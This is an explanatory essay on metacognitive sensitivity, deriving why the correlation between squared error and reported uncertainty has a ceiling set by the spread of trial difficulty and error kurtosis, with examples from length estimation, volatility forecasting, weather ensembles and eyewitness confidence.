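# Metacognitive sensitivity: what the correlation between error and reported uncertainty measures

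## What does it mean to know when one is wrong, and how would a correlation show it?

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well an agent's confidence separates its better answers from its worse ones. For example, a person estimating lengths by eye might say that a table is 120 centimetres long, give or take 3, and that a pencil is 17, give or take 1. She does this for many objects, and a friend then measures each one with a tape. If her larger give-or-take figures tend to go with her larger errors, she has some knowledge of when she is wrong. A common measure of this knowledge is the correlation, across the objects, between how far off she was and how far off she expected to be.

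Psychologists count knowing when one is wrong as part of metacognition, which *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) defines as the mechanisms that let people form beliefs about their own mental operations. This ability has everyday uses. A student who overrates her grasp of a subject, for example, stops studying too early. Machines can need it too. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to take into account how reliable each of its predictions is.

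### Estimates, errors and what an ideal agent would hold

A trial is one question or stimulus, which the agent answers with one estimate and one report of uncertainty. If the table turns out to measure 123 cm, the error on that trial is −3 cm and the squared error, e², is 9 cm². The reported uncertainty, u, is the agent's stated expectation of its squared error on that trial. Hardly anyone talks in square centimetres, so "give or take 3" counts here as a standard deviation, and squaring it gives u = 9. (The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squared distances from their mean; the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.)

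An ideal agent would hold a probability distribution over the true value, given all its evidence, and not just an estimate and a margin. Statisticians call this distribution the posterior. In *Probabilistic and rich individual working memories revealed by a betting game*, for example, people who had to remember a colour placed several bets on what it might have been, close together when they felt sure and far apart when they did not. For 32 of the 34 participants, a wider spread of bets went with a larger error in the first bet.

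Suppose the length estimator looks at another table and assigns probabilities of ¼ to 118 cm, ½ to 120 cm and ¼ to 122 cm. Her best estimate is the mean, 120 cm. Her expected squared error is ¼ × 4 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2 cm², which is the variance of the posterior, and she should say "give or take 1.4 cm", its square root. If she answered 121 cm instead, the expected squared error would be 3 cm². Lengyel, Popović and colleagues (2015) model estimation in the same way in *On the role of time in perceptual decision making*, with the posterior mean as the best estimate and the expected squared error of that estimate as subjective uncertainty. The trial difficulty, v, is the variance of the error on a trial, given all the information the agent has. Here v is 2, and an agent that knew its own uncertainty perfectly would report u = 2.

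The error is squared, even though centimetres are easier to think in, because a variance is a forecast of a squared error. If her posterior has a variance of 9 and matches the facts, her squared error will average 9 over many such trials, whatever the shape of the distribution. The average absolute error does depend on the shape. A standard deviation of 3 implies an average absolute error of about 2.4 if the distribution is normal (a bell curve), but 3 if she is always exactly 3 cm too high or 3 cm too low. The drawback of squaring is that large errors count for a great deal, as six trials are enough to show.

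### Six trials by hand

The length estimator judges six objects. For three of them she says "give or take 1", and for the other three "give or take 3".

| Trial | Give or take (cm) | u (cm²) | Error (cm) | e² (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | −2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 25 |

The error–uncertainty correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation between the last column and the third. A Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and compares two columns of numbers by asking whether they stand above and below their own averages on the same trials. Here u averages 5 and e² averages 5.58. On trial 1 both fall short of their averages, and multiplying the two shortfalls gives (1 − 5) × (0.25 − 5.58) = 21.3, which counts in her favour. On trial 4 she was wary and turned out to be nearly right, so the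 product is (9 − 5) × (1 − 5.58) = −18.3, which counts against her. The six products add up to 106, and their average, the covariance, is 17.7. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two columns, 4 for u and 8.77 for e², gives

ρ = 17.7 / (4 × 8.77) ≈ 0.50.

Her reports look fairly accurate, so the correlation of 0.50 should not be taken to mean that she only half knows when she is wrong. The squared error averaged 1.17 when she led her friend to expect 1, and 10 when she led him to expect 9. Three trials at each level prove little, but it is hard to see what she should have said instead. The correlation can also rise when her reports become less accurate. If the error on the last trial were 3 cm instead of 5 cm and everything else stayed the same, the squared errors at her "give or take 3" level would average only 4.67, about half of what she announced, yet the correlation would rise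 to 0.59.

Real experiments raise the same problem. In *Humans incorporate trial-to-trial working memory uncertainty into rewarded decisions*, Honig, Ma and Fougnie (2020) showed people four coloured circles and, after a delay, had them pick out the colour of one circle on a colour wheel and draw an arc around their answer. A wider arc was more likely to contain the true colour but earned fewer points if it did, so the arc worked as a give-or-take figure with money at stake. Arc size and absolute error had a rank correlation (a correlation between the two orderings) of 0.31. That is well above zero, so people knew something about how wrong they were, but the 0.31 alone doesn't show whether they knew a little or nearly everything there was to know. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024), which deals with error bars from machine-learning models,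 argues that researchers should not use this kind of correlation on its own to compare or validate methods without a target value, and that the target cannot be 1. The right target for the length estimator's 0.50 is still an open question.

Part of the answer involves kurtosis, because the sixth trial had so much influence on the result. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the errors divided by the square of their variance, and it is high when a few errors are far larger than the rest, giving the distribution heavy tails. For example, two archers can have the same average squared miss even if one lands every arrow a hand's width from the centre, while the other lands nearly every arrow much closer but occasionally misses widely. The second archer's errors have higher kurtosis.

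Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argued that kurtosis can be interpreted unambiguously only in terms of a distribution's tails, and that it indicates almost nothing about how pointed the peak is, which is what many people have learned it describes. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and Lengyel and colleagues subtract 3 to get the excess kurtosis, κ, so a normal distribution has κ = 0. For the six errors in the table, measured from zero, the average fourth power is 108.0 and the square of the average squared error is 31.2, so their ratio, the kurtosis, is about 3.5. The single error of 5 cm contributes 625 of the 648 that the fourth powers add up to.

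### Sensitivity is not calibration

The length estimator could be good at telling her better estimates from her worse ones and still give margins that are far too narrow. Calibration is agreement between the stated level of uncertainty and the average size of the errors at that level. For numerical estimates, Levi and colleagues define it as the mean squared error matching the stated variance at every level, so the cases where the agent states a variance of 9 should have a mean squared error of 9.

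An agent can have either sensitivity or calibration without the other. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who states 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. Anyone who noticed the pattern could sort the right answers from the wrong ones without a mistake, so this person's sensitivity is perfect. But the person is badly calibrated, because the answers given with 99% confidence are never right. Levi and colleagues describe the reverse case, a forecaster that attaches the same uncertainty to every prediction, and that uncertainty matches its average error. The length estimator would do this if she said "give or take 2.4" about all six objects. Her u would be 5.58 for each object, equal to her mean squared error, but her friend couldn't use it to decide which object to measure again.

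The correlation responds to sensitivity. If she had given her margins in the table as 1 mm and 3 mm instead of 1 cm and 3 cm, she would have been far too confident, but ρ would still have been 0.50, because shrinking every u by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. Engineers who test error bars therefore tend to report two numbers. For instance, *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, a 2026 paper on simulating atoms, uses a rank correlation between stated variance and squared error to test whether the uncertainties are informative, and a separate calibration error to test whether their scale is right.

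Psychologists collected confidence ratings long before anyone drew these distinctions carefully. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* traces the practice to Peirce and Jastrow in 1885 and to Fullerton and Cattell in 1892. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) quote the early psychologist Henmon, who found a positive correlation on the whole between confidence and accuracy but concluded that confidence "is not a reliable index of accuracy". They judge that later work largely supports this, since it finds that people have some metacognitive sensitivity but that it often fails them. Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* reports that much of the early research instead concerned calibration and found many cases of overconfidence and underconfidence. Those findings revealed little about how people arrive at their confidence, since a habit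 of giving high or low ratings could explain many of them. Fleming and Lau also warn that a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy changes with such habits and with how well people do the task, so researchers who study right-or-wrong answers have developed other measures.

### Three things one might know

"Knowing when one is wrong" is a loose phrase, and at least three kinds of knowledge would fit it.

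One is knowledge of the error itself. If the length estimator knew that she had said 3 cm too little, she would add 3 cm and the error would be gone. Lengyel and colleagues make this point about their ideal observer: its uncertainty can predict only the expected squared error, because an observer that could predict the actual error would simply subtract it from the estimate. (They note one exception. Someone who knew that she was exactly 3 cm out, but not in which direction, would know her squared error and still be unable to correct it.)

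The argument assumes that the agent can still revise its answer, but some answers are actions that can't be undone. *Psychophysical dissection of temporal error monitoring* (Öztel and Balcı, 2025) analysed experiments in which people reproduced a duration of a few seconds with two key presses, then rated their confidence and said whether they had gone too long or too short. Confidence fell as the errors grew, and the judgements of direction also tracked the real errors, so people can sometimes notice a particular error once they have made it. But *Awareness of both global uncertainty and feedback in human time estimation* (Desai, Bader and Wiener, 2025) cites other studies in which people could tell that they had missed but not in which direction. In that paper's own experiment, errors shrank when people got a second try at the same duration, but they had just received feedback on whether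 their first try was on target, so self-knowledge alone may not explain the improvement.

Knowing which questions are hard is a much less demanding kind of knowledge. Suppose the first three objects in the table lay on the desk and the other three stood across the street. The length estimator could follow a rule of reporting 1 for near objects and 3 for far ones, without considering how well she had seen each one. She would get the same ρ of 0.50, and so would a stranger who knew the rule but had never seen her make an estimate. Distance here is a difficulty cue, a visible feature of the question that lets an agent guess its likely error without monitoring its own processing.

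The remaining kind is knowledge of how large this person's error is likely to be on this trial. She may judge the same table twice from the same chair and see it well the first time and badly the second, because she blinked or her mind wandered. Nothing visible about the table has changed, but v has, and her give-or-take figure should change with it. To try to separate this knowledge from reliance on cues, Honig and colleagues simulated the correlation that would arise if people set their arcs purely by the colour of the circle, say because they knew that they remembered pinks badly. It averaged 0.010, against the observed 0.31. Simulations with the spread of colours in the display, or with the distance to the most similar colour, gave 0.016 and 0.006. People were evidently using information about their own memory that they could not have got from those features of the display. Someone with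 complete knowledge of this kind would report v exactly on every trial, but would still not know whether the next error would be half a centimetre or five.

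## Why can an agent with perfect knowledge of its uncertainty not reach a correlation of one?

Even if the length estimator reports v exactly on every trial, she can't predict how far each estimate will be from her friend's tape measurement, so the correlation stays below one. Lengyel and colleagues calculate how far below in the supplement to their paper. If v is 1 for half of her objects and 9 for the other half, and her errors follow a normal distribution, ρ approaches about 0.40 over many trials. Her correlation of 0.50 over six trials is slightly above this long-run value, which can easily happen with so few.

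### The assumptions

The derivation needs three assumptions:

- Her errors average zero at every level of difficulty. If she tended to guess high on distant objects and knew it, she would already have corrected for it.
- She reports u = v on every trial.
- The distribution of her error has the same shape on every trial and differs only in width. An error at v = 9 then behaves like an error at v = 1 stretched by a factor of three, and one value of κ (which has to be finite) covers the whole experiment.

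Lengyel and colleagues derive the unbiased errors and exact reports from the single idea that the true value behaves like a random draw from the agent's posterior. For the table to which the length estimator gave probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼ for 118, 120 and 122 cm, she answers 120. If her posterior matches the true frequencies, a quarter of such tables measure 118 cm, which makes her error +2 cm, and another quarter measure 122 cm, which makes it −2 cm. Her errors have the same shape as her posterior, flipped left to right, so they have the same variance and kurtosis.

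The paper presents the constant shape as a simplification. Even an ideal observer's posterior could change shape between trials. For example, if she sometimes mixed up two objects, her posterior would have two peaks on those trials and one on the rest.

### The derivation

E[ ] denotes an average over many trials, m is the average difficulty E[v], and s² is the variance of v across trials. For the length estimator, m is 5 and s² is 16, because v is either 1 or 9, and both are 4 away from 5. The variation in difficulty, ω², is s²/m² = 16/25 = 0.64.

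The covariance, which is the top of the fraction that gives ρ, equals the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

Cov(e², u) = E[e²u] − E[e²] × E[u].

Since she reports u = v, the first term is E[e²v]. Among all the trials with a particular v, the squared error averages v, so e²v averages v². The first term is therefore E[v²]. The averages of e² and of u both equal m, which leaves

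Cov(e², u) = E[v²] − m² = s².

So the covariance between her squared errors and her reports equals the variance of the difficulty. In her case, that is E[v²] − E[v]² = (1 + 81)/2 − 5² = 41 − 25 = 16.

The variance of u is also s², because u and v are the same number on every trial. The variance of the squared error takes one more step, and this is where kurtosis comes in:

Var(e²) = E[e⁴] − m².

At a fixed difficulty, the average fourth power of the error is (κ + 3)v², by the definition of kurtosis. Averaging over all difficulties gives E[e⁴] = (κ + 3)E[v²], and E[v²] is s² + m², so

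Var(e²) = (κ + 3)(s² + m²) − m² = (κ + 3)s² + (κ + 2)m².

With normal errors κ is 0, and the length estimator's figure is 3 × 16 + 2 × 25 = 98. Putting the pieces together,

ρ = s² / √( s² × [(κ + 3)s² + (κ + 2)m²] ),

and dividing the top and the bottom by s² gives the formula in the paper:

ρ = 1 / √( κ + 3 + (κ + 2)/ω² ).

The length estimator's ceiling, the value of ρ she would reach by reporting v exactly on every trial, is 1/√(3 + 2/0.64) = 1/√6.125 ≈ 0.404.

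The average difficulty, m, appears in the formula only through ω². If she halved all her errors by moving closer to everything, v would be 0.25 and 2.25 instead of 1 and 9, but ω² would still be 0.64 and her ceiling would still be 0.404. Lengyel and colleagues get the same result for an ideal observer who gathers more evidence. If the errors are normal and the extra evidence shrinks v by the same factor on every trial, the errors get smaller but the correlation doesn't change. ρ depends on how unequal the trials are in difficulty, and falls to zero if they are all equally hard.

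### No other report does better

There is a more general result that does without the assumption about shape. Let u be the expected squared error given everything the agent has to go on. The covariance of e² and u then equals the variance of u, by the same argument as before, and so

ρ² = Var(u) / Var(e²).

For the length estimator, that ratio is 16/98 = 0.163, and its square root is again 0.404. The other 82 of the 98 comes from chance variation within trials. If an error is normal with mean zero and variance v, its square has mean v and variance 2v². That variance is 2 on her easy trials and 162 on her hard ones, for an average of 82.

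Yu (2018), in *On Conditional Correlations*, credits this identity to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, who showed that the square root of the ratio is the highest correlation with the outcome that any function of the available information can have. So she couldn't raise her score by reporting something cleverer than her honest expectation. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020), a paper about fairness in machine learning, has a short proof. Let f be any report that she could work out from her information. Whenever she has the same information, f is the same and e² averages u, so f has the same covariance with e² as it has with u. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

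correlation of f with e² = (correlation of f with u) × ceiling.

No correlation exceeds one, so no f beats the ceiling, and f reaches it only if it rises in a straight line with u.

Suppose she judges equal numbers of objects with v = 1, 4 and 9, and her errors are normal. The variance of v is 10.9 and the variance of e² is 76.2, so the ceiling is √(10.9/76.2) = 0.378. If her friend forgets to square her give-or-take figures and uses 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 4 and 9, the correlation drops to 0.990 × 0.378 = 0.374, because the unsquared figures correlate at 0.990 with v.

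The same equation also gives the correlation between her reports and the true difficulty. If she scored 0.30 over thousands of trials with a ceiling of 0.404, that correlation would be 0.30/0.404 = 0.74. This is a much better measure of her self-knowledge than the 0.30, but calculating it requires knowing the ceiling.

### Why 0.577 is the limit for normal errors

Her friend might try to raise the ceiling by making the test more uneven, with some objects under her nose and others at the far end of a field. This works up to a point. As ω² grows, the term (κ + 2)/ω² shrinks towards zero, and for normal errors the formula approaches

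ρ = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577.

Even 0.577 is hard to reach in practice. If half the objects are easy and half are hard, ω² stays below 1, because the standard deviation of two equally common positive numbers is always smaller than their mean. ρ therefore stays below 1/√5, or about 0.447, no matter how distant the hard objects are. It can get closer to 0.577 only if the hard objects are rare. If she measures 99 objects almost perfectly for every one she has to guess at, ω² is about 99 and ρ is about 0.575.

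The correlation ρ stops there because she knows exactly which object in the hundred will be hard, but not how large her error on it will be. Nearly all of the squared error in the test comes from that object. If v is 9 for the hard objects, the squared error on them averages 9, with a standard deviation of 1.41 × 9, or 12.7. Her friend can't make this random variation negligible by choosing harder objects, because it grows in proportion to the difficulty. At v = 900, the standard deviation is 1,270. If the standard deviation stayed the same while the difficulties spread out, the correlation would approach one.

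### Knowing the error, except for its sign

To predict her squared error better than this, the agent would need to know something about the particular error she is about to make, and she would normally use that knowledge to correct her estimate. She cannot do this when she knows the error's size but not its direction. Suppose a traveller's watch shows three o'clock, and the traveller remembers crossing one time zone but not whether the journey went east or west. The time is then either two or four. Three o'clock is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error, even though the traveller is certain that it is wrong. The expected and actual squared errors are both exactly 1.

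Now give the length estimator errors of this kind. On easy trials she is always 1 cm out and on hard trials always 3 cm out, in a direction that she can't guess. Her squared error is then always 1 or 9, the same as her report, so the two columns are identical and their correlation is one. The formula agrees. When the error is always plus or minus the same amount, e⁴ equals v², so the kurtosis is 1 and κ is −2. That is the lowest value κ can take, because the average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average. The (κ + 2) terms vanish and

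ρ = 1/√(−2 + 3) = 1,

for any ω² above zero.

The traveller literally "knows when it is wrong", but nearly any other agent that understands itself perfectly knows only how wrong it is likely to be. Such an agent can say that this estimate will probably be worse than the last one, but it will often be mistaken, because an easy trial can go badly and a hard one can go well. A ρ of 0.40 might come from an agent with nothing left to learn about its own uncertainty, or from one that has much to learn but was tested on questions that varied more in difficulty.

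The limit of 0.577 doesn't hold for people who can't change their answers, such as those in the key-press experiments that Öztel and Balcı analysed. Suppose that the part of the error a person notices has a variance of 3 and the unnoticed part has a variance of 1, with both parts normal and independent and every trial equally hard. After the press, the person's expected squared error is 1 plus the square of the noticed part, which has a variance of 2 × 3² = 18. The whole error has a variance of 4, so its square has a variance of 2 × 4² = 32, and the identity gives ρ² = 18/32, or ρ = 0.75. The correlation exceeds 0.577, even though difficulty doesn't vary, because the errors no longer average zero given what the person knows when reporting. A researcher who finds a correlation above the limit in a large experiment should therefore check whether people could still change their answers when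 they reported their uncertainty.

### The same bound in finance

Economists met this problem in the 1990s when forecasting volatility, or how much a price is likely to move. A volatility model predicts the variance of the next day's return (the percentage change in the price), just as the length estimator predicts the variance of her next error. The squared return corresponds to e², and the forecast to u. Researchers often judged the forecasts by R², the share of the variation in squared returns that the forecasts account for. In this setting, R² is the square of the correlation.

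In *Answering the Skeptics*, Andersen and Bollerslev (1998) list earlier studies of stocks, bonds and currencies with R² values from 0.001 to 0.106, and note that such low values had led people to suspect that the models were of little practical use. They then tested a standard model called GARCH(1,1), in which each day's forecast is a constant plus α times the previous day's squared return plus β times the previous day's forecast. They fitted it to five years of daily exchange rates between the US dollar and the German mark and between the dollar and the Japanese yen, then forecast the next 260 weekdays. R² was similarly low, at 0.047 for the mark and 0.025 for the yen, which correspond to correlations of 0.22 and 0.16.

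They then asked what R² would be if the model were exactly right and each forecast were the true variance of the next return. For GARCH(1,1) the answer is α²/(1 − β² − 2αβ). With the yen estimates, α = 0.104 and β = 0.844, this is 0.0108/0.1121, or 0.096. For the mark it is 0.064. A forecaster who knew the variance perfectly would have had correlations of only about 0.31 and 0.25. They also showed that R² cannot exceed one divided by the kurtosis of the shocks. For normal shocks this is 1/3, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.577, the same limit as for the length estimator.

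*On the statistical properties of multiplicative GARCH models* (Conrad and Kleen, 2016) shows that the bound doesn't depend on GARCH(1,1). Its expression for the R² of a perfect variance forecast is the square of the formula for ρ that Lengyel and colleagues derived for perception. The paper also explains why R² rises when volatility becomes more variable, even though perfect forecasts then miss the squared returns by more on average. The total variation in squared returns grows faster than the misses do.

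None of this proves that the volatility models were good, since a bad model would have a low R² as well. To find out, Andersen and Bollerslev needed a better measure of how volatile each day had really been. One squared return per day is a very noisy measure, because a price can swing wildly for hours and end up where it began. So they split each day into shorter periods, squared the return in each one and added up the squares. The forecasts were the same as before. The table compares the resulting R² with the values that they expected from a correct model, which they got by simulating a version of it in which prices move continuously. (This is why the expected values for whole days differ slightly from 0.064 and 0.096.)

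| Length of each period | Mark, actual | Mark, expected | Yen, actual | Yen, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.089 |
| Eight hours | 0.133 | 0.151 | 0.095 | 0.198 |
| One hour | 0.331 | 0.383 | 0.237 | 0.419 |
| Five minutes | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.392 | 0.488 |

With five-minute returns, the mark forecasts account for ten times as much variation as they first seemed to, and they do almost exactly as well as a correct model should. The yen forecasts fall short of that standard in every row. Andersen and Bollerslev could raise the last figure to 0.456 by leaving out the two most volatile days, but a good volatility forecast should be useful on such days. Even with a perfect measure of each day's volatility, the expected R² would have been only 0.495 for both currencies, because volatility also changes during the day in ways that the model can't foresee the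 evening before.

*Network Realized GARCH–Itô Models* (2026), which studies how volatility spreads between assets, gives the measurement error of daily squared returns a variance of 2v², where v is the day's true variance. The same 2v² limits the length estimator. The paper also shows that this noise biases models fitted to daily data, so that past volatility seems to have less influence on later volatility than it does.

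Psychologists have no equivalent of the five-minute return. A trading day contains 288 five-minute periods, and each gives separate evidence of how volatile the day was. The length estimator makes only one estimate, and so one error, when she looks at a table. Her friend could ask her to judge the same table 288 times, but she would remember her earlier answers and her attention would drift, so v would change between looks.

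## Why does the correlation vanish when every trial is equally hard?

If every object is equally hard to judge, the length estimator can know her own uncertainty perfectly and the correlation won't show it. Suppose her friend lays out forty planks across the street, all in the same light, so that v is 5 for each one. She says "give or take 2.24" every time, which makes u about 5. Her reports are right, because her squared errors average 5. But a correlation measures how two quantities vary together, and her reports don't vary. The covariance and the standard deviation of u are both zero, so calculating ρ means dividing zero by zero, which leaves the correlation undefined.

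Real reports vary a little. If she sometimes says 2.2 and sometimes 2.3 for no particular reason, her friend can calculate a correlation, but its long-run value is zero because the variation is unrelated to her errors. In any one set of forty trials, the correlation will typically be within 0.16 of zero.

The ceiling also falls towards zero as the planks become more similar in difficulty, even though her self-knowledge remains perfect, because the term (κ + 2)/ω² in the formula grows without limit as ω² shrinks. Suppose v is 4.5 for half of the planks and 5.5 for the other half. Her squared errors on the harder planks are larger by 1 on average, but squared errors in this test have a standard deviation of about 7, so the difference is small compared with the variation due to chance. Lengyel and colleagues conclude that an experiment needs trials of varying difficulty for the correlation to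 be meaningful.

### How the ceiling rises with the spread of difficulty

The table gives the ceiling for normal errors when half of the trials have one variance and half have another. The last column gives the chance that her error on a random hard object is larger than her error on a random easy one. For normal errors, this chance is (2/π) × arctan(hard standard deviation / easy standard deviation), with the angle in radians. If the standard deviations are 1 and 3, it is 0.637 × 1.249, or about 80%.

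| Two variances (cm²) | Give or take (cm) | ω² | Ceiling | Larger error on the hard object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | undefined | 50% |
| 1 and 1.33 | 1 and 1.15 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 1.41 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 61% |
| 1 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 70% |
| 1 and 9 | 1 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 80% |
| 1 and 100 | 1 and 10 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 94% |

The ceiling rises quickly at first and then hardly at all. In the bottom row, she correctly predicts which of two objects will give the larger error 94% of the time, yet her correlation is still only 0.44.

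That is already close to 1/√5, or 0.447, the limit for two equally common levels. If the variances are a and b, with b the larger, their mean is (a + b)/2 and each lies (b − a)/2 away from it, so

ω = (b − a)/(b + a).

For 1 and 100 this is 99/101, or 0.98. It reaches 1, and the ceiling reaches its limit, only if she makes no errors on the easy objects.

At the other end of the table a simpler formula will do. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula for ρ by ω gives

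ρ = ω / √(κ + 2 + (κ + 3)ω²),

and when ω² is very small, the last term hardly matters. So ρ is about ω/√(κ + 2), provided κ is not close to −2. With normal errors and ω² = 0.02, ω is 0.141 and the approximation gives 0.141/1.414 = 0.100. The exact figure is 0.099.

A correlation this small takes many trials to detect. Over n trials, chance alone moves a correlation near zero by about 1/√n. The true correlation has to be about 2.8 times that size to have a four-in-five chance of passing the usual 5% significance test. With 800 trials, that is 2.8 × 0.035, or 0.099. So it would take roughly 800 trials to detect any metacognitive sensitivity, even in an agent that knows its uncertainty perfectly. With variances of 1 and 9, about 50 would be enough. Most agents know their uncertainty imperfectly, so testing them takes more trials. If an agent's reports correlated at only 0.5 with the true difficulty,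 its score in the 0.02 test would be about 0.05, and detecting it would take more than 3,000 trials.

### The same agent in two tests

Suppose the length estimator takes two tests. The narrow one has objects with v = 4.5 and v = 5.5, and the wide one has objects with v = 1 and v = 9. The average difficulty is 5 in both, so her errors are equally large overall. If she reports v exactly, her correlation is 0.07 in the narrow test and 0.40 in the wide one.

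Dividing each score by its ceiling corrects this for a perfect agent, who gets 1 both times, but only partly for an imperfect one. For example, an agent's reports might each be too high or too low by 0.5 cm², at random. In the wide test this hardly matters, because her reports still correlate at 0.99 with the true difficulty and she scores 0.40. In the narrow test, 0.5 cm² is as large as the differences she is trying to report, so the correlation drops to 0.71 and her score to 0.05. Her reports are exactly as accurate in both tests, but someone comparing 0.71 with 0.99 might conclude that she knew herself less well during the narrow one.

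Psychometricians, who study how well tests measure people, call a similar effect restriction of range. Suppose an entrance exam correlates at 0.50 with later grades across all applicants, and a university admits a group whose exam scores vary only half as much. The standard formula for the correlation in the new group is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²),

where r is the old correlation and k is the new standard deviation of the scores divided by the old one. Here it gives 0.25/√0.8125, or 0.28. The exam predicts grades as well as it did before, in the sense that an extra point goes with the same improvement in grades and the grades scatter just as widely around the prediction.

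Only half of this applies to the length estimator. When she reports v exactly, her squared error rises by 1 cm² on average for each extra 1 cm² she reports, in both tests. But the squared errors scatter more widely around her reports on harder trials, and their average variance around those reports is 50.5 in the narrow test and 82 in the wide one. With her narrow score of 0.07 and k = 8, the standard formula gives a correlation of 0.49 for the wide test, but she would get 0.40.

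The slope of the line relating error to reported uncertainty is therefore steadier than the correlation. Lengyel and colleagues measured this slope in five people who judged the tilt of short lines and showed their uncertainty by the length of a pen stroke. More lines on the screen, or fainter ones, raised both the errors and the reported uncertainty, but the slope and intercept didn't change detectably. Five people are too few to rule out a modest change. The result also doesn't support the claim in the paper's discussion that difficulty leaves the correlation itself unaffected, because a slope can stay the same while the correlation changes a great deal, as happens between the length estimator's two tests.

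Exam designers have a similar problem when they correlate success on one question with the total score. *The Expected Value of a Point-Biserial (or Similar) Correlation* recommends comparing the observed correlation with the expected one, which removes the need for arbitrary rules such as deleting every question below 0.2. A 0.2 cutoff would reject the length estimator on the narrow test, where the highest achievable correlation is 0.07.

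### A forecast with little variation to predict

Weather forecasters can't choose their trials, and sometimes the days may not differ much in difficulty. Jewson (2003), in *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, studied a year of temperature forecasts for London's Heathrow airport. Each forecast came from an ensemble of 51 parallel predictions, with their average as the estimate and their spread as a natural measure of its uncertainty. The raw spread varied a lot, with a standard deviation between 20% and 50% of its mean. Jewson then calibrated it by fitting a constant plus a multiple of the spread to the actual errors. The calibrated spread varied barely more than chance alone would produce with 51 predictions.

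For 51 draws from a normal distribution, chance alone makes the spread vary by about 10% and the variance by about 20%, so ω² is roughly 0.04. A forecaster whose uncertainty varied this little, and who always reported it exactly, would have a correlation of only about 0.14. When Jewson fitted the methods on one half of the year and tested them on the other, forecasts that used the calibrated spread did no better than forecasts with the same uncertainty every day.

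Jewson saw two possible explanations. The true uncertainty may have varied very little from day to day, with the ensemble tracking it well but exaggerating the changes, or it may have varied more, with the ensemble tracking it badly. Jewson thought the second explanation more likely, and more hopeful because it left room for better forecasts, but had no reliable way to tell which was right.

### Eyewitnesses who all had the same view

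The spread of difficulty has mattered most in research on eyewitnesses. In a typical experiment, people watch a staged crime, try to pick the culprit out of a lineup and say how confident they are. Their answers are either right or wrong, so the formula for squared errors doesn't apply directly, but a narrow range of difficulty still lowers the correlation. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that the early studies mostly found correlations between 0 and 0.20. Courts noticed these results, and in 2012 the Connecticut Supreme Court wrote that courts across the country accepted that there was "at best a weak correlation" between a witness's confidence and accuracy.

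Lindsay, Read and Sharma (1998), in *Accuracy and Confidence in Person Identification*, suspected that the correlation had been low partly because researchers usually calculated it among people who had all seen the culprit under the same conditions, or under conditions that were all fairly bad. Real witnesses' viewing conditions differ far more. One gets a glimpse of a stranger in the dark, and another talks to him for several minutes in good light. Lindsay and colleagues therefore varied the viewing conditions widely. The correlation averaged 0.36 within their four conditions, but it was 0.59 when they pooled all the witnesses.

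Lindsay, Nilsen and Read (2000), in *Witnessing-condition Heterogeneity and Witnesses' Versus Investigators' Confidence*, repeated the test with 144 pairs of students, one playing the witness and the other the investigator. Half the witnesses watched a three-minute video of a man in several places and outfits, and saw the lineup straight afterwards. The other half watched for ten seconds, were told to pay attention to the location, and did two other tasks before the lineup. The lineup had eight photographs and a "not present" option, and the man was not always in it. Witnesses with the good view were right 85% of the time and rated their confidence at 7.6 out of 11 on average. Those with the poor view were right 33% of the time and averaged 4.1. The investigators, who didn't know which video the witness had seen, asked questions and then rated how accurate they thought the witness was.

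| Correlation with accuracy | Good view | Poor view | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness's confidence, all decisions | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Witness's confidence, only those who picked a photograph | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Investigator's confidence, all decisions | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The middle row is based on small numbers, since only nine witnesses with the poor view picked the right man and only four with the good view picked a wrong one. The top row is more reliable and has the same pattern.

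Pooling the groups raises the correlation because a good view makes witnesses both more accurate and more confident. Lindsay and colleagues argue that the increase isn't an artifact of pooling, since more variation in one measure isn't enough to raise a correlation. If height and blue eyes were slightly correlated among men and equally so among women, and blue eyes were just as common in both sexes, pooling men and women would make heights vary more without strengthening the correlation. For pooling to raise the correlation much, the conditions also have to include some good ones. Lindsay and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cutler, Penrod and Martens in which accuracy ranged from 17% to 55% across conditions, and the pooled correlation was only 0.20.

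This is a good answer to the charge of artefact, but the higher correlation doesn't mean that the witnesses were better at judging their own accuracy than the lower ones suggest. Suppose a stranger knew only which video each witness had watched, and assigned high confidence to everyone with the good view and low confidence to everyone else. Those ratings would have a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy, compared with 0.55 for the witnesses' own confidence. The viewing condition is a difficulty cue, and most of the pooled correlation could have come from it. The witnesses did know something more, since their confidence still helped to predict accuracy after Lindsay and colleagues took the condition into account. The investigators' ratings added nothing further.

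The right correlation to use depends on the purpose. A detective comparing witnesses from many different crimes is closer to the pooled case, while a jury weighing two people who stood side by side at the same robbery is closer to the within-condition case. Nobody knew how widely real cases vary, and Lindsay and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacked systematic research on how often, and in what circumstances, the accuracy of an identification comes into question.

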